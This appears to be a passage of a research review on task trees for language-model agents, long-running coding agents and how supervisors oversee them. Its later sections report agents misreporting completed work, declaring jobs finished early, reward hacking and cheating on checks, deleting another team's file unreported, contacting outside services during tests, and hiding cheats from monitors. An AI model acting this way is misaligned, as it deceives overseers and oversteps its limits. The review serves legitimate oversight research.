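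The system also never rebuilt its tree on eight of the 16 questions it got wrong. Rebuilding starts when the system detects that it has not settled the question, so a confident wrong answer can end the run before recovery begins. This is the same weakness as a false pass in ProcLLM.

The version with one worker per task rebuilt almost twice as often as the full system. It had no orchestrator to follow up on gaps or send a second worker to verify an answer, so more tasks came back unresolved and the planner had to compensate. Better work within each task may therefore reduce the need for recovery.

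The researchers tested only small trees, with at most two levels below the main question and four subtasks per task, and allowed a single rebuild. The results do not show what would happen in a much larger tree, where an early mistake could affect far more work.

### Recovery with only the last action

All the language-model systems above let their agents see more of the past than ProcLLM does. ReCAP normally keeps the last 64 exchanges. Agents in ReAcTree and Task-Decoupled Planning see everything they have done on their current subgoal. In HTN-Orchestrate, an orchestrator sees all the reports returned for its task and the work still in progress, and each worker can take up to 70 turns.

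This history probably matters for recovery. The ReCAP agent could see that it had already tried to use the blocked chopping board. In a ProcLLM agent's list of recent commands, five changes to the solver look the same whether each fixed a fault or all five made the same mistake. To recognise that it is stuck, the agent needs a note of what it tried and why that failed. The scaffold could guarantee part of that record by copying the checker's feedback into the notes whenever a task fails.

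HTN-Orchestrate's planner is closer to a last-action agent because it works from summaries and does not see the workers' searches. Its rule about evidence would help ProcLLM in much the same way as ClueFlow's links between notes and browser actions. For example, a departure date of 6 March would stand out next to a quoted request for 5 March.

ProcLLM would also need a way to reopen a finished task. Its tree records the order of the tasks but not which later ones relied on a given note, so the scaffold could not determine exactly which tasks to redo. The safe choice would be to repeat everything from the faulty task onwards. The Detroit booking would leave enough steps to do this. On a job that uses most of its step allowance the first time, the agent would have to record what each task depended on or risk running out of steps before it finished the repair.

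## Observations of systems in use: long coding runs with task lists and notes

Programmers now leave coding agents to work for hours or days, and these agents have a milder form of ProcLLM's memory problem. They keep a full transcript while they work, but a long job produces more text than the context can hold. When the context fills up or the session ends, work resumes from whatever the agent left in its files. Most of the evidence about these agents comes from the people who built or used them, not from controlled experiments.

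### Forgetting between sessions

The essay *the coming loop* explains that the scaffold (which these developers call a harness) can add a second loop around the ordinary agent loop. If the model stops before the job is finished, the outer loop sends it another message or starts a fresh session. These agents lose their earlier results only when a fresh session starts, whereas a last-action agent does so on every turn of the inner loop.

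Within a session, a coding agent avoids most of the difficulties that a last-action agent faces. It can keep the request and the specification in view together, so it doesn't need to keep reopening them. It can see that it has already tried a fix twice, and it can wait to learn which facts matter before it writes anything down.

When a new session starts, the agent again knows only what is in its files. Suppose an agent tries a code library, finds that it doesn't work, and removes it. The code now looks as if the agent had never tried the library, so without a note the agent may well try it again in the next session.

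A coding agent leaves a fuller record than ProcLLM's agent. It normally saves its work with git, a program that stores every committed version of the files with a message about what changed. A new session can read that history, compare versions and run the tests. But a coding agent loses its memory less predictably, because it can run out of context in the middle of a feature, before it has written any notes.

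### A feature list, a progress file and a routine

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes how Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading coding model, worked on a large web application from a short prompt, such as a request for a copy of the claude.ai website. The agent tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context halfway through a feature. The agent in the next session found undocumented, half-written code and spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the app to work again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that some features existed and declare the whole job finished.

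Anthropic's engineers responded by giving the first session a different prompt from the rest. That session sets up the project for the later ones:

| What the first session creates | Contents |
|---|---|
| Feature list | Over 200 features for the claude.ai copy, all marked as failing |
| Progress file | A log of what each agent has done |
| Start-up script | The commands that launch the app |
| First git commit | A record of the files added so far |

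Each entry in the feature list has a category, a description, test steps and a pass/fail status. The entry for the "new chat" button, for example, has steps for clicking the button and checking that the new conversation appears in the sidebar. Because every feature starts out as failing, the agent in a later session can see how much work remains.

Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot*, a talk by two members of Anthropic's staff, set out the routine for every later session:

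1. Find the working folder and read the progress file.
2. Run the start-up script and a quick test to confirm that the app works.
3. Choose one feature that does not yet pass.
4. Build it, then try it in a browser that the agent controls.
5. If it works, commit the code and mark the feature as passing.
6. If any features remain, start another session with an empty context.

The second step keeps the agent from building on an app that the last session broke. The engineers stored the feature list as JSON because their models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text.

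Working on one feature per session is slow. The software package *autonomous coding*, which has the same two kinds of session, generates 200 test cases and warns users to expect 5 to 15 minutes per coding session. At one feature per session, the whole list would take 17 to 50 hours.

The agent that builds a feature also judges whether it passes. It has better evidence than ProcLLM's checker because it can click a button and see what happens. Even so, Prabaker and Wilson describe agents accepting a button that looked finished but had no working code behind it.

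A long feature list can also preserve bad decisions. Prabaker and Wilson explain that the first session could write hundreds of features before any code existed, and later sessions then had to implement any design mistakes in the list. ProcLLM's fixed tree has the same weakness.

### Summaries and fresh starts

When the context fills up, a scaffold can either start a new session or use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary and continues the same session. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up to its 2025 account, compares the two. Compaction preserves some continuity, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its perceived context limit, which Anthropic's engineers call "context anxiety". Starting a new session avoided this, as long as the handoff files contained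 enough information for the next agent to continue.

Opus 4.5 mostly lacked this tendency, so Rajasekaran stopped using fresh sessions and relied on compaction. In the talk, however, Prabaker attributed the tendency to Opus 4.5 and said it disappeared with Opus 4.6. Both accounts come from the same company and describe the same line of work, so their disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on such details.

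An agent may not know that its history is incomplete. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, set up an agent so that a single message triggered compaction, then asked whether it had experienced any. The agent said no. When Waites pointed out the summary in its context, the agent said it was a briefing the system supplies at the start of a conversation. After Waites added a line giving the number of compactions so far, the agent answered correctly. This was an informal test of one agent, but the line is easy to add. ProcLLM's prompt already includes a similar warning.

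Waites also warns that losses build up over repeated compactions, and suggests letting the agent or user pin important documents so that the scaffold restores them word for word each time. A feature list on disk offers similar protection because compaction does not shorten it.

Newer models have not removed the need for this. In *agent handoffs and human bottleneck* (July 2026), a developer reports that agents with the latest models keep going far longer than seemed possible a year earlier, but still would not give a whole project to one session, because a model can use its context poorly long before the context is full.

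### A separate evaluator

Rajasekaran's main change was to have a separate agent judge the work. A planner agent expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator agent builds the app one feature at a time in stages called sprints. An evaluator agent opens the running app in a browser and tests it as a user would.

Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree. In one project, the agreement for the sprint on a game's level editor had 27 criteria. If the work falls below the threshold on any of the evaluator's grading criteria, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of faults.

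The evaluator was poor at first. It found real problems but dismissed them as minor and approved the work, and it tested only the obvious cases. Rajasekaran repeatedly read its logs, looked for judgements a person would not have made, and changed its prompt. After several rounds its grading seemed reasonable, though it still missed bugs in the less accessible parts of the app. These changes lowered the evaluator's false-pass rate, but Rajasekaran does not report the rate before or after.

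To test the whole system, Rajasekaran gave the same request for a retro game maker to a single agent and to the three-agent version, both using Opus 4.5. The single agent's app looked plausible, but its game characters did not respond to the keyboard. The three-agent version produced a game Rajasekaran could play, although one level had a wall too high to jump. The three-agent run cost more than 20 times as much as the single-agent run. Prabaker put the three-agent run at about six hours and $200, so the single-agent run must have cost less than $10.

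The comparison is based on one run of each version, and the system's designer judged both. The single agent had a smaller budget and lacked the planner's specification, which listed 16 features. With $200, it could have made 20 attempts, and one of them might have worked. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

The evaluator's bug reports are better evidence of its value, because anyone can confirm a bug without a comparison group. For example, the evaluator found a fault in how the server matched web addresses to functions. Prabaker said the automated tests did not detect it, but it could have broken the app in real use.

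Rajasekaran then tried to find out which parts of the system were necessary. The first attempt removed so much at once that when performance fell, it was hard to tell which missing part was responsible, so Rajasekaran began removing one part at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work, and with it the generator no longer needed sprints. The generator built a music production program in about four hours for $124, with the evaluator checking only after each full build. The evaluator still found a recording button that switched on and off without recording anything.

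The model and the task both changed between the two projects, so the second shows only that Opus 4.6 could manage without sprints on one app. The result still fits the theory, because checking only at the end wastes more work when something is wrong, and this waste matters less as the model makes fewer mistakes.

The evaluator also helped with recovery. Prabaker and Wilson report that in the experiments with Opus 4.6, agents would discard a large amount of work and start again when their scores stopped improving, and that the evaluator could ask them to do this.

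### Planners and workers at Cursor

Wilson Lin of Cursor, a programming tools company, tried to have agents build a web browser from scratch. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that hundreds of agents worked for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. These figures don't measure the quality of the code, which Lin expected to have flaws. Cursor did not intend the browser for use outside the company.

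The failed designs are more informative than the totals. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026), describes them in order:

| Design | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| One agent with a detailed plan | It lost track of the work and often announced success far too early |
| Equal agents sharing a task file | They spent most of their time waiting for access to the file, and avoided hard tasks |
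| A planner, an executor, workers and a judge | The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan could not adapt to new problems |
| One executor that also did the planning | It stopped giving out work, did tasks itself and claimed to have finished early |

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can give part of the job to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker at the bottom carries out one task on its own copy of the code, without seeing the rest of the project. It then reports to the planner that requested the task, including any concerns and departures from the instructions. The planner can use the report to change what comes next, much as ReCAP revises its list after every subtask.

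Lin had agents rewrite their working notes often instead of adding to them, so that old information would not accumulate. According to the January account, the system still needed periodic fresh starts because agents drifted from their goals or focused too narrowly on one part of the work.

At this scale, requiring every commit to be free of errors could bring the system to a halt, because many agents would abandon their own tasks to fix one small mistake and interfere with one another. Lin therefore allowed some errors through. Their number stayed small and steady because other agents soon fixed them, and Lin suggests a final clean-up before release. The earlier calculations assume that a single false pass ruins the whole job, so they do not apply to a project where later agents can repair the damage. They apply better to a flight booking, where nobody checks the date again.

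### A loop around a plan file

Some developers use much simpler setups. In July 2025 Geoffrey Huntley published the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, which in its basic form is one line of code that repeatedly gives a coding agent the same prompt. Pocock describes a fuller version in *11 Tips For AI Coding With Ralph Wiggum*. In each round, a new agent reads a plan file and a progress file, picks a task, runs the tests, adds to the progress file and commits its work. Pocock allows 5 to 10 rounds for small jobs and 30 to 50 for larger ones.

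The loop ends early if the agent's reply contains a set phrase for completion. This is fragile in the same way as ProcLLM's search for "PASS: TRUE", and here the phrase comes from the agent that did the work. Pocock once asked for tests of every command in a program. After three rounds, the agent reported that it had covered all the "user-facing" commands. It had decided that commands labelled internal did not count, although Pocock used them, and had excluded them from the coverage report. Pocock now lists the exact files the work must cover.

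A person can change the plan while the loop is running. If a finished feature turns out to be wrong, Pocock sets its mark back to failing and adds a note, and the agent works on it again in a later round. ProcLLM has no way to reopen a finished task. But the plan file, like ProcLLM's tree, does not record which other features relied on the faulty one.

Good checks do not help much if the plan is wrong. In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex (2026) recalls writing half a page about a personal productivity tool, then having one loop turn it into specifications and another build the tool. Dex did not read the specifications before the second loop started. The result was bad, and the specifications turned out to be far from what Dex wanted.

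Dex prepared another loop better, spending about an hour with a colleague on a document of coding standards. The loop then wrote its own plan and reorganised a codebase over six hours. The team mostly liked the result but never used it, because other people's changes to the same code soon conflicted with it. Dex now prefers to run such a loop once a night and merge one small change each morning.

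Developers disagree about when to use a single agent running in a loop. In *everything is a ralph loop*, Huntley argues for a single process that does one task per round, and considers networks of communicating agents an unnecessary complication. Lin found one agent far too slow for building a browser. The two were building different things, and neither account compares the approaches on the same job. In *I mostly stopped using Ralph* (2026), another developer limits unattended loops to routine updates, simple set-up work and tightly specified tasks, and objects that the tool is checking its own work.

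Anthropic, Lin and Pocock all describe agents that declared a job finished too early, and Lin saw this both with Opus 4.5 and after switching to OpenAI's models. These reports are good evidence that the problem is common. The developers also chose similar remedies, but that is weaker evidence that the remedies work, because these developers read one another's posts. Pocock, for example, took both the progress file and the pass marks from Anthropic. Controlled tests, such as the coding experiments by Fan and colleagues, are a better guide to what each part adds.

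### Are these lists task networks?

Most of these task lists are not HTNs, though they share some of the parts.

| System | Division of work | Written condition for "done" | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's feature list | One flat list | Test steps for each feature | The agent that built it |
| Sprints with an evaluator | A specification divided into sprints | Criteria agreed before each sprint | A separate agent |
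| Cursor's final design | Planners, subplanners and workers | None in Lin's account | The planner reads the worker's report |
| Pocock's loop | One flat list | Test steps for each feature | The agent, with automated tests |

In HTN terms, a feature list is a single compound task, "build the app", divided once into a couple of hundred primitive tasks. The test steps serve as effects, but they describe how to check a feature, not how to build it. The list has no ordering constraints between features. Pocock found that agents tended to choose the first item or the easiest, so the prompt has to put architecture and connections between modules first. A task network could set that order in advance.

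Cursor's planners come closer to a task tree, because they divide work repeatedly and can wait for results before dividing it further. But the tree exists only in the planners' decisions during that project. None of the four systems has reusable methods like those in ProcLLM's travel tree. A feature list for a chat website, for example, is no use in building a music program.

Rajasekaran left technical instructions out of the planner's specification because a wrong detail at the start would spread into everything built on it. The planner describes what to deliver, and the generator works out how to build it. This is sensible when nobody has built the app before, whereas the people who wrote ProcLLM's trees already knew how to solve the problems.

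The drawback is that an agent can meet the goal in a way the user did not want. Erol, Hendler and Nau illustrated this with the difference between building a house and having one. Lin ran into it at Cursor, where the agents were told to write the browser from scratch but used some existing libraries for parts they could have written themselves. For a later run, Lin added a list of banned libraries.

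## Oversight: what the task tree shows and what it misses

A person supervising an agent for hours cannot read every command it issues, so they need a shorter account of the work. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing a system before use, monitoring it while it runs, and investigating incidents afterwards. A task tree can help with all three if it accurately describes what the agent does.

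### What a supervisor can read

Before a run, the tree shows what the agent is meant to do and is short enough to review. Someone who read the eight travel tasks with the user's $3,000 budget in mind might notice that none of them has the agent add up the prices, and could insert the missing task. The gap would be harder to spot in a transcript, which records only the steps the agent took.

During the run, the scaffold always has one current task. If the agent is still on "choose a departing flight" after 60 steps, the supervisor can tell that it is stuck without reading any of its commands. When a task passes its check, there is also a natural opportunity to pause for approval or change the remaining tasks. ProcLLM has no such pause, but a designer could easily add one because its loop already stops at that point.

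After the run, the supervisor has several records, and how far to trust each one depends partly on who wrote it.

| Record | Who writes it | What a supervisor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Task tree | A person or a model, before the run | What the agent was supposed to do, and in what order |
| List of finished tasks | The scaffold | Which tasks passed their checks |
| Result of each check | The checking model | Whether that model thought the effect held, given certain files |
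| Notes | The agent | What the agent chose to write down |
| Full log of actions and programs | The scaffold, if it saves one | What the agent did |

The agent cannot add a task to the list of finished tasks just by saying it is done, but several of ProcLLM's checks rely on notes the agent writes.

A last-action agent's short context also makes its individual decisions easier to examine. If the scaffold saves each context, a supervisor can read all the input the agent had for a particular decision.

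### HierarchiCraft

*HierarchiCraft* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets users control an agent through its task tree. A language model drafts an outline of the job, and the system converts it into HTN methods with preconditions. The user sees the plan before the agent acts. They can approve a large task as a whole or open it and approve its parts, and they can pause the work at any level. The display hides finished subtasks and highlights the current one.

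The user can correct a plan by choosing another method whose preconditions hold, editing a task directly on the screen, or describing a new method in ordinary language. The system stores the correction as a method or a precondition and can reuse it in later runs. In ProcLLM, by contrast, a person would have to edit the tree's file to correct the procedure.

To find out what users needed, Zhou and colleagues watched ten people use three existing agents for tasks such as shopping, planning a trip and playing a game. The agents' most common error was misreporting what they had done. One agent's log listed four items as added to a shopping cart that contained only two. One participant said, "I think I would believe what it said". Corrections were also unreliable. An agent that should have booked a hotel for 4–12 July chose 9–12 July and, after the user corrected it, 4 July to 12 August.

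The ten participants wanted to see a plan before the agent started, open only the part where they suspected a mistake, and interrupt the work. HierarchiCraft offers all three, but the participants did not use it. The paper's abstract says that HierarchiCraft improved users' understanding, oversight and confidence in a comparative evaluation, but the rest of the paper doesn't describe that evaluation or give its results. The paper is therefore good evidence of what people want from such an interface, but it doesn't yet show that HierarchiCraft helps them catch mistakes.

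A detailed tree also takes effort to read. *Plover* (2026) describes another interface for inspecting and editing an agent's plan, and reports a trial of an early version with six people. One found it mentally taxing to open each step, and another preferred a short summary to checking every change. A supervisor who has to approve dozens of small tasks may start approving them without reading. A designer could ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, such as paying for a ticket.

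### Do agents follow a plan in the prompt?

Many agents, including the coding agents that Fan and colleagues tested, write a plan but have nothing that makes them follow it. A supervisor who reads such a plan needs to know how closely the agent will follow it.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues measured this in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) with three models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They used household tasks from ALFWorld, software issues from SWE-bench Verified, and website tasks from Mind2Web and WebArena. For each task, the model chose whether to write a fixed list of steps, a list to revise along the way, a hierarchy of subgoals, or several alternative plans. The plan then went into the prompt of an ordinary ReAct agent using the same model, and no code enforced it.

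Afterwards, a program matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions. It counted the plan as kept if every step that called for an action had a match, in the planned order. The agent could take any number of extra actions in between, and the program did not check whether an action had worked. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
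|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench. The paper is also inconsistent about WebArena. Its text gives rates of 66% to 69% for plans that average fewer than four steps, while its table gives the wider range above and average plan lengths between five and seven steps.

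Agents kept long plans less often than short ones. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a plan counts as kept only if every step matches. If agents keep 40% of five-step plans and each step is equally and independently likely to match, they will keep only 16% of ten-step plans. The decline on Mind2Web is roughly this steep. On ALFWorld it is steeper, and agents kept almost no plans of eight or more steps.

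On ALFWorld, agents kept between 1% and 11% of their hierarchical plans, compared with 31% to 49% of the lists they could revise as they worked. The hierarchical plans were about twice as long, though, which may explain much of the difference.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because it is hard to judge when an agent has kept to a plan. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on only 71. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's kappa with each of them was about the same, at 0.31 and 0.34.

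Leaving the plan is not always a mistake. In one published run, the plan was to carry two pillows to a sofa, finding and fetching them one at a time. The agent found both on the same armchair and tried to pick them up together, then had to go back for the second. A supervisor who had read the plan would still have had a fair idea of what the agent was doing, but could not have relied on a ten-step plan to predict what it would do at step eight.

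### When code enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also ran the plans with code that controlled what the agent worked on next. For a hierarchical plan, one model call divided the task into subgoals, and the code handed them to workers in order, much as ProcLLM's scaffold hands out tasks. The table shows DeepSeek's success rates.

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Model's chosen type, enforced | Hierarchical plan, enforced | Best type, enforced |
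|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44% | 48% | 72% | 84% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38% | 36% | 42% | 44% | 44% |
| WebArena | 46% | 47% | 46% | 54% | 58% |
| Mind2Web | 6% | 4% | 5% | 4% | 6% |

The paper's abstract highlights gains from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench. Both compare a plan in the prompt with the best-performing enforced type, so they combine the benefits of enforcement and of a better type of plan. The 92% comes from a type that carries out three or four alternative plans, each from a fresh start, and picks the best result. An agent without a plan reached only 53% with three attempts and the same method of picking the best result, so extra attempts alone do not explain the 92%.

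The middle column is a fairer test of enforcement, because the model chose the type of plan in both conditions. In that column, enforcement added 24 points on ALFWorld and about five on SWE-bench, but made almost no difference on the two website benchmarks.

Oota and colleagues count the enforced runs as faithful to the plan by construction, without scoring them, because the code starts the subtasks in the planned order. ProcLLM is faithful in the same sense. Its scaffold guarantees that the agent receives "choose a departing flight" before "choose a returning flight", but it does not determine what the agent does once it has the task.

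The guarantee also does not mean that the agent completes the plan. With a limit of 24 steps, agents with enforced hierarchical plans finished every subtask in 30% to 41% of ALFWorld runs, under 2% of Mind2Web runs and at most 0.5% of SWE-bench runs. Many runs with unfinished plans still succeeded. DeepSeek solved 84% of the ALFWorld tasks but finished the whole plan in only 37%, so in at least 47% it reached the goal with part of the plan undone. Nearly all its successes on SWE-bench also left part of the plan undone. A supervisor who judged those runs by their progress through the tree would have counted many successes as failures. In ProcLLM the opposite error is more likely, where every subtask is marked complete but at least one was passed wrongly.

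Reviewing the plan in advance may not help much either. A model scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing how the runs turned out. The correlation between a plan's score and the agent's success was never above 0.18, so the scores accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success. Most plans scored well, so the scores varied little, and a person who knew the task might judge better. But a sensible-looking plan can still fail for reasons that only appear once the work begins.

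### Installing a missing library

ProcLLM's agent tried to install a missing Python library while carrying out a task, and the tree doesn't control what the agent does within a task. Hsiao and colleagues had left the agent's programs unrestricted so that it could solve problems creatively.

A supervisor watching the tree would have seen nothing unusual, because the agent had a current task and was writing a program, as it should. ProcLLM's list of recent commands gives only the action and the file name, so a program that installs software looks the same there as one that searches for flights. The completion check would probably have missed it too. For the outbound flight, for example, the check covers the notes, the request and the problem specification, but not the program.

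Hsiao and colleagues report no damage, and programmers routinely install libraries. The incident matters because the same opening would have let a program delete files or send data elsewhere, and Hsiao and colleagues warn that a task tree is not a sufficient safeguard.

The limit has to be on the machine that runs the code. A designer can block network access and remove permission to install software, then alert the supervisor whenever a program tries to connect or install anything. AISI had such an alert while testing five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. According to *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the tests (茄子, 2026), a setup error had made one task impossible. The model working on it kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems, which set off a security alarm. The attempt did no harm, and AISI tightened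 its safeguards afterwards.

### When the agent aims at the check

Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. It differs from an honest mistake that slips past a checker because the agent works to pass the check instead of doing the task.

A completion check can encourage an agent to game it. ProcLLM shows the agent the effect of its current task, which is what the checker tests for, and for many tasks the agent also writes the notes that the checker reads. The agent could invent a flight number and a suitable price to pass the check on the outbound flight. Hsiao and colleagues do not report that any agent did so, and the evidence that agents game their checks comes from other settings.

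In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The choice of model can therefore greatly affect how often an agent cheats. These rates do not predict how often an agent would cheat in ProcLLM, which ran older models on different tasks.

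In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a build cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done. If a task tree had defined the task's effect as "the cache has enough free space", the task would have passed, and the checker would have worked correctly because the condition was true. The fault would have been in the effect, which didn't require that other teams keep their files.

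More precise wording can help. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was being tested on its ability to play chess, and left a chess program within its reach. The model used the program in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then added a written definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by itself. In five further games, the model did not use the program, and lost. The difference is far too large to be chance, but five games are too few to rule out that the model would still cheat fairly often. A careful definition also works only against shortcuts that its author has anticipated, at least in outline.

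A check is harder to game when it reads the world directly instead of the agent's account of it. In the shopping example, a check of the agent's log would have found four items, while a check of the cart would have found two. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes an HTN system whose program reads the state of the game after every action, then goes down from the top of the tree to the first unfinished task. Its checks can return "unknown" as well as true or false, so an object the game has not loaded yet does not count as evidence that a task is done. ProcLLM's checker can only pass or fail a task, even when the files it receives are not enough to decide.

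Direct checks are easier to build for a game, where a program can look up every object, than for a request such as "a flight that fits the user's preferences". A designer could still add the search output to the files for the flight check, but the agent writes the program that produces that output and could make it print an invented flight. To rule this out, the scaffold would have to repeat the search itself.

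Supervisors can also measure how often their agents cheat. Efroni adapted a set of command-line tasks by planting shortcuts in them. A program can detect when an agent takes one, so no person or model has to judge. Someone who often runs a task tree could do the same with a few practice requests, for example by leaving a file of ready-made answers where the agent should not look.

### Notes and reasoning as evidence

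An agent that has cheated may not admit it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated and most would not say so when asked. The rates ranged from 7.8% of tests for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to 茄子. Some models searched the internet for ready-made solutions or attacked systems that were not the target. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case.

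A last-action agent's notes might seem better evidence than its answer to a direct question, because the agent needs the notes for its work and false ones would mislead it as well as the supervisor.

This argument covers the facts that the agent carries forward, but not its reasons. An agent that notices the same shortcut afresh at every step need not write it down, and one that invents a flight needs to record only the flight number. The agent can also overwrite its notes, so a supervisor who reads the final file may miss what it contained earlier. The scaffold can solve that last problem by saving every version where the agent cannot change it.

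Training could also make the notes less reliable. ProcLLM's agents use ready-made models and were not trained on the completion checks. Training an agent to pass such checks would reward notes that satisfy the checker, whether or not they were accurate. The notes might then become less useful to a supervisor even as more tasks passed. It would be safer to base the reward on a human-written test of the final result and leave the notes unscored.

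Oversight may also get harder as models improve, a possibility that Taylor and colleagues examine using 25 expert interviews. For example, if models began to solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, a supervisor would have less to read. A task tree would still record which task the agent was on and which checks had passed, but not why the agent acted as it did.

Notes can also spread bad ideas. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% did. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it rejected.

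The agents in that experiment were reading about other agents, so the result may not apply to an agent reading its own notes. But the result complicates the earlier suggestion that the scaffold should copy the checker's feedback into the notes after every failure. If the feedback describes a shortcut the agent tried, the agent will see that description at every later step. The scaffold could keep the full feedback in a log for the supervisor and add to the notes only what remains to be done.

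A complete log is the best record of what an agent did, but finding the important line in it is hard. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes Meta's HackBench test, which consists of 169 logs from research agents. In 41 of them the agent really cheated, and the researchers inserted cheating commands into the other 128. A log averages 264 commands, and typically only one of them is the cheat. The model being tested has to pick out the cheating commands, and it loses points for both missed cheats and false alarms. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100, and all but one of the others scored below 53. The US standards agency NIST searched agents' logs for cheating using an automated tool and human review, and it warns that it may have missed some cases.

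The log is still worth keeping. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived their users, contains 25 that involved both. In five of these, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even if the user had looked more closely. But no agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. A catalogue like this is likely to miss any agent that did conceal its actions, which is another reason to store the log where the agent can't access it.

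The task tree can make such a log easier to search. If the scaffold labels every command with the current task, a supervisor who doubts the price of a flight can go straight to the commands for "choose a departing flight". With 264 commands spread evenly over eight tasks, the supervisor would have 33 to read. Nobody has tested whether these labels help people or models find cheating. They would help less when the cheating spans several tasks, for example when the agent alters a program in one task and relies on it in another.
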